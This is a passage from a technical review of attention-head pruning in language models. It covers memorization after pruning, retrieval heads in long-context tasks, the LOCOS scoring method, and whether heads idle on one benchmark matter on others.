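The models probably retain much of what they memorized. On memorized text, the average gap between the logits of GPT-2-XL's top two tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86, still more than twice the 1.76 on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that someone might recover the training text with longer prompts or by sampling less probable tokens, so the method doesn't guarantee privacy.

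They suggest that the removed heads helped recitation by putting nearly all their attention on single tokens. In GPT-2-XL, heads gave one token more than 95% of their attention 1.76 times as often on memorized text as on other text. After pruning, the ratio was 1.32. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Memorized text is also easier for the model to predict, and they didn't compare it with other text that was equally predictable.

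#### A second benchmark and a missing test

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also fitted gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Model | Heads removed | Original accuracy | With gates | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 558 of 1,200 | 61.3% | 61.5% | 20.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 249 of 1,024 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 244 of 1,024 | 78.1% | 77.6% | 41.0% |

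These gates closed a different set of heads from the WikiText gates, but the paper doesn't report the overlap. In GPT-2-XL, the two sets contain 729 and 558 heads, and the model has only 1,200, so they must share at least 87. Two sets of those sizes chosen independently at random would share about 339. In the Pythia models, the two sets could have no heads in common.

The study tested each pruned model only on the benchmark used to choose its heads, so nobody knows whether GPT-2-XL can still predict the last words of LAMBADA passages without the 729 heads it doesn't need for Wikipedia. Testing each pruned model on the other benchmark would take little work and would directly measure how far redundancy on one benchmark carries over to the other. The study lists the use of only two benchmarks among its limits, noting that they may not reflect factual recall or long-context reasoning. The results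 also come from only three models of moderate size, none trained to follow instructions.

One of the controls probably contains a copying error. The paper gives identical recitation counts for GPT-2-XL after random removal in both experiments, although one removed 729 heads and the other 558. The Pythia counts differ between the experiments, as they should, and also show that random removal suppresses recitation.

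### Heads that copy from long documents

Some heads seem to matter mainly when a model has to find something in its input. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first described these retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model a question that only the hidden sentence could answer. They counted a hit for a head whenever the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was about to write.

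Between 3% and 6% of the heads scored hits on more than a tenth of the tokens, and 45% to 73% never scored any. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50 out of 100, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. Without its retrieval heads, a Llama 2 model still wrote fluent English but made up the answer, so a test of fluency could have missed the problem.

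Switching off retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct made little difference on MMLU or GSM8K when the model answered directly, but it significantly hurt performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, probably because each step refers back to the question and to earlier steps. Whether a head is redundant can therefore depend on the prompt, even when the questions are the same.

This could help explain why Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its correct GSM8K answers when pruned by sink score, while its multiple-choice scores barely changed. Sok and colleagues also tested the pruned model on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and its score fell from 0.128 to 0.084. But they didn't check whether the deleted heads were retrieval heads.

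#### The count grows with the amount of text

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same criterion one token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads met it at each step, but 238 met it at least once during the test. A single step would therefore suggest that about 99% of the heads play no part in retrieval, compared with 77% over the whole test.

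Switching off the heads that met the criterion at each step did far more damage than switching off the same number of heads with the highest average scores. When the researchers switched off 20 of the heads active at each step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though some of the retrieval heads that are usually strongest became active in their place. But the criterion is loose. A head may attend to the right token by coincidence or without writing anything useful, so 238 may overstate the number of heads that help.

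By contrast, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the retrieval scores of individual heads stay highly consistent across documents in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible, because a head that copies only names would be idle at most steps but could have the same average score in every document that contains names. If this consistency is general, adding even one long document to a calibration set could reveal many of the retrieval heads that short texts miss.

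#### Answers that the model can't copy

A model sometimes has to find a passage without copying from it. For example, it might have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and answer "Yuki", the name of a person the document connects with the tower. Under Wu and colleagues' criterion, a head gets no credit for this, because the token it attends to isn't the token the model writes.

The LOCOS method, from *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, scores heads by what they write. It takes the logit projection toward the correct answer and splits it into the contribution $\phi_j$ from each position $j$ that the head attends to. If the relevant sentence has $n$ of the $N$ tokens in the text, the score is

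$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{sentence}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{sentence}} \phi_j$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose a 10-token sentence contributes 1.3 and the other 990 tokens contribute 9.9 in total. Scaled down to 10 tokens, the rest of the text contributes 0.1, so the score is 1.2. The subtraction removes any push toward the answer that a head gives regardless of what it reads.

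The researchers then disabled the 50 top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, about 4% of its 1,152 heads. NoLiMa tests the kind of retrieval in the "Yuki" example and is scored by the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong requires tracking an object through a long story.

| Test on Qwen3-8B | Original | 50 LOCOS heads disabled |
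|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | 0.401 | 0.000 |
| MuSiQue | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| BABILong | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The model still recalled facts from training and did simple arithmetic as well as before. Someone who tested it only on those skills would conclude that all 50 heads were redundant. Disabling 50 random heads left the NoLiMa score between 0.36 and 0.40. Heads that pushed toward the answer mainly because of other parts of the text were also safe to disable, so the collapse wasn't simply due to removing heads that favored the right answer.

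Disabling the heads also damaged the copying of hidden sentences in five of the six models tested, though by less, so the heads aren't specific to this one kind of retrieval. On MuSiQue and BABILong, the score fell by at least 0.10 in eight of the 12 combinations of model and test, with weaker results outside the Qwen3 family. The experiment disabled each head by replacing its query with an average query instead of zeroing its output. The query then no longer varies with the text, but the head still adds something to the residual stream, so deleting the head could do a different amount of damage.

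Engineers have no agreed list of retrieval heads to protect. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) compared its detection method with Wu and colleagues' on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two top-32 lists shared only eight heads, though one would be expected by chance. Removing the 32 heads on the new list made the model fail the hidden-sentence test almost completely, while removing the 32 on the older list did much less harm.

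#### Do retrieval heads have small outputs on ordinary text?

If retrieval heads have small output norms on ordinary text, pruning by output norm on that text would select some of the most important heads in the model for removal. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of retrieval heads' output norms on ordinary text.

The best evidence is indirect. Wu and colleagues found that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. First tokens usually have short value vectors, so the heads' outputs were probably very small. But the documents were long and did contain an answer, and the heads may behave differently on short articles with nothing to retrieve. A retrieval head could also copy smaller things from ordinary text, such as a name from the previous sentence, and so have a considerable output.

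The missing experiment is to compute the layer-relative output norms of Qwen3-8B's 50 LOCOS heads on Wikipedia articles and on NoLiMa, then count how many heads fall below the usual threshold on Wikipedia but not on NoLiMa.

### Are some heads unneeded on every task?

These could be special cases, and a large set of heads could still be unneeded on every task. The best evidence comes from Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. They tested Meta's OPT-66B, which has 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks, including science questions, common sense and reading comprehension. For each task they ranked the heads by gradient score and removed them without retraining. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

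Those heads differed from task to task, but the rankings also transferred between tasks. For three tasks, Bansal and colleagues pruned the model using the task's own ranking, rankings from other tasks, and a ranking averaged over all 14 tasks. Accuracy stayed almost the same in every case until half the heads were gone. With 70% removed, pruning by the ranking from ReCoRD, a test of reading long passages, sharply lowered accuracy on two common-sense tests when the prompt contained no solved examples.

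They also tried the average ranking on two tasks that hadn't contributed to it. It came within one or two points of the task's own ranking on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, but transferred less well to LAMBADA. The rankings from ReCoRD correlated least with those from other tasks. LAMBADA and ReCoRD both depend on reading a passage closely, so some heads that look unneeded on other tasks may carry information across longer texts.

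This is good evidence that about half of OPT-66B's heads are unneeded for short questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about current models, because OPT-66B barely beats guessing on MMLU, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that it may be undertrained. None of the tests required a long written answer. The head rankings also changed with the prompt format. For the same task, rankings with no solved examples and with one had an average correlation of only 0.39.

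Two findings from earlier sections do not establish that heads idle on one task are idle on others. Michel and colleagues found a correlation above 0.5 between test sets, but both sets were for the same task, such as translating news and translating online comments. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found similar thresholds on three multiple-choice tests and similar shares of inactive heads in each layer, but neither result shows that the same heads were inactive. In a layer with 32 heads, two tests could each flag five heads and have none in common.

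Whether a head keeps its role across tasks seems to depend on the role. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that recognize which task a prompt poses from heads that learn the task from the prompt's examples. The task-recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the task-learning heads varied substantially.

Testing a head on more inputs of the same kind cannot show that it is unnecessary for other kinds. Suppose a head were idle on all 14,042 MMLU test questions. If these were a random sample of what people will ask, one could be 95% confident that the head would be needed on fewer than about 3 in 14,042 future inputs, or 0.02%. That is a strong result for questions like those in MMLU, but it sets no limit for computer code or 50,000-token documents, because the sample contains none.

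### What a low score says about a head's function

A low output norm on a calibration set justifies saying that a head is unused on those texts, or more cautiously that it is hardly used, since even a short vector can matter. It doesn't show that the head has no function. A researcher who believes it has none will leave it out of any explanation of the model, including explanations of behavior that the calibration texts never prompted.

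Specialized heads are easy to mistake for redundant ones when only a few support each skill. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads that matter for particular skills, including mathematics, programming and rhyming. In five model variants, removing the top five heads for a skill substantially damaged that skill but left general language ability largely intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads identified on one dataset also mattered on other datasets that tested the same skill. Five heads are less than 0.5% of that model's 1,024, so their removal could easily go unnoticed on a general benchmark.

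It also takes more evidence to show that a head is useless than to show that it has a function. If removing a head does no harm on a thousand texts, it might still do harm on another kind of text, whereas reliable harm on a single kind of text is enough to show that the head has a function. It therefore makes sense to search for a quiet head's function before calling it useless. A researcher can run the model on a wide mix of texts, including code, several languages, long documents and step-by-step calculations, find the passages where the head's output is largest, and test the effect of removing the head there. Computer code was enough to reveal a function for the head in Llama-2-7B that Guo and colleagues found idle on Wikipedia.
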